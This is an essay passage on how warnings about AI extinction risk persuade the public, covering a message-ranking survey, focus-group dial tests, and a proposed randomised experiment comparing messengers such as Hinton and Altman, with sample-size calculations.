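People can believe a warning without acting on it. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations concerned about AI's dangers, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least persuasive in each set. A message scored higher the more often people chose it as most persuasive and the less often they chose it as least persuasive.

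Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, with existential risk last. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second-to-last, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. The ranking is relative because every choice had to have a loser, so messages about extinction might still have persuaded some people. The three extinction messages also can't represent every way of making the argument, and none tested whether it would have been more convincing coming from a well-known scientist.

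The finding is more credible because it is awkward for the researchers, who take extinction risk seriously. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. The third would also explain why a film about nuclear war could alarm viewers in 1983, because people had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

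Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to a script as they listened. In July 2026, participants heard that catastrophe was plausible because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of a real attack involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like fearmongering.

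The test suggests that citing an incident persuades people better than citing a chief executive, but it can't establish how much better, because Engagious does not give the number of participants and changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, the August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. It would also be a mistake to apply the result to Hinton and Bengio, because Musk, Altman and Amodei sell the technology they warn about, which gives a suspicious listener a reason to dismiss them.

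Participants in the July groups, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, supported all six safety measures they heard about, such as tests by the Department of Energy and a way to turn off AI in a crisis. If that is true of voters generally, Hinton doesn't have to convince them that AI might kill everyone in order to get the kind of regulation he wants.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

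No published experiment appears to have compared how people respond to the same warning from Hinton or Bengio and from other speakers. An experiment with messages about AI's environmental effects found very little difference between a scientist and a journalist as the messenger, but the scientist was not a Nobel laureate warning about his own work.

The extinction statement of 2023 would be a convenient text for such a test. Because Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Altman all signed it, researchers could attribute the same sentence to any of them without deceiving anyone. They could assign people at random to six groups:

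| What the group reads | What a comparison would show |
|---|---|
| An unrelated text | The starting level of concern |
| The statement, with no name | The effect of the message itself |
| The statement, from Hinton, an AI scientist | The effect of his name |
| The statement, from Hinton, a Nobel laureate | The effect of the prize |
| The statement, from Altman, the head of OpenAI | Whether a company chief persuades less |
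| The laureate version, followed by LeCun's reply | The effect of expert disagreement |

The researchers should ask for opinions only after the reading, so that nobody feels pressure to change an earlier answer. They should ask separate questions about the chance of extinction, everyday worry, political priority and present harms. A second survey four weeks later would show whether any advantage from using a famous speaker had faded, as it did among the Yale students in 1951.

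To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in concern from 45 to 50 per cent, each group would need about 1,560 people:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.05² = 1,560

Six groups would come to about 9,400 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments.

Reading a sentence is still very different from watching Hinton for 13 minutes. To study a real broadcast, researchers could recruit people beforehand, invite a random half to watch, and later compare everyone they invited with everyone they did not. This would avoid comparing people who chose to watch with people who didn't, two groups that may have differed from the start. If the invitation raised viewing by 40 percentage points and concern by 2, watching raised concern by about 5 points (2 ÷ 0.4) among those who watched because they were invited. Detecting a 2-point change would take nearly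 10,000 people in each half, which may be one reason nobody seems to have tried.
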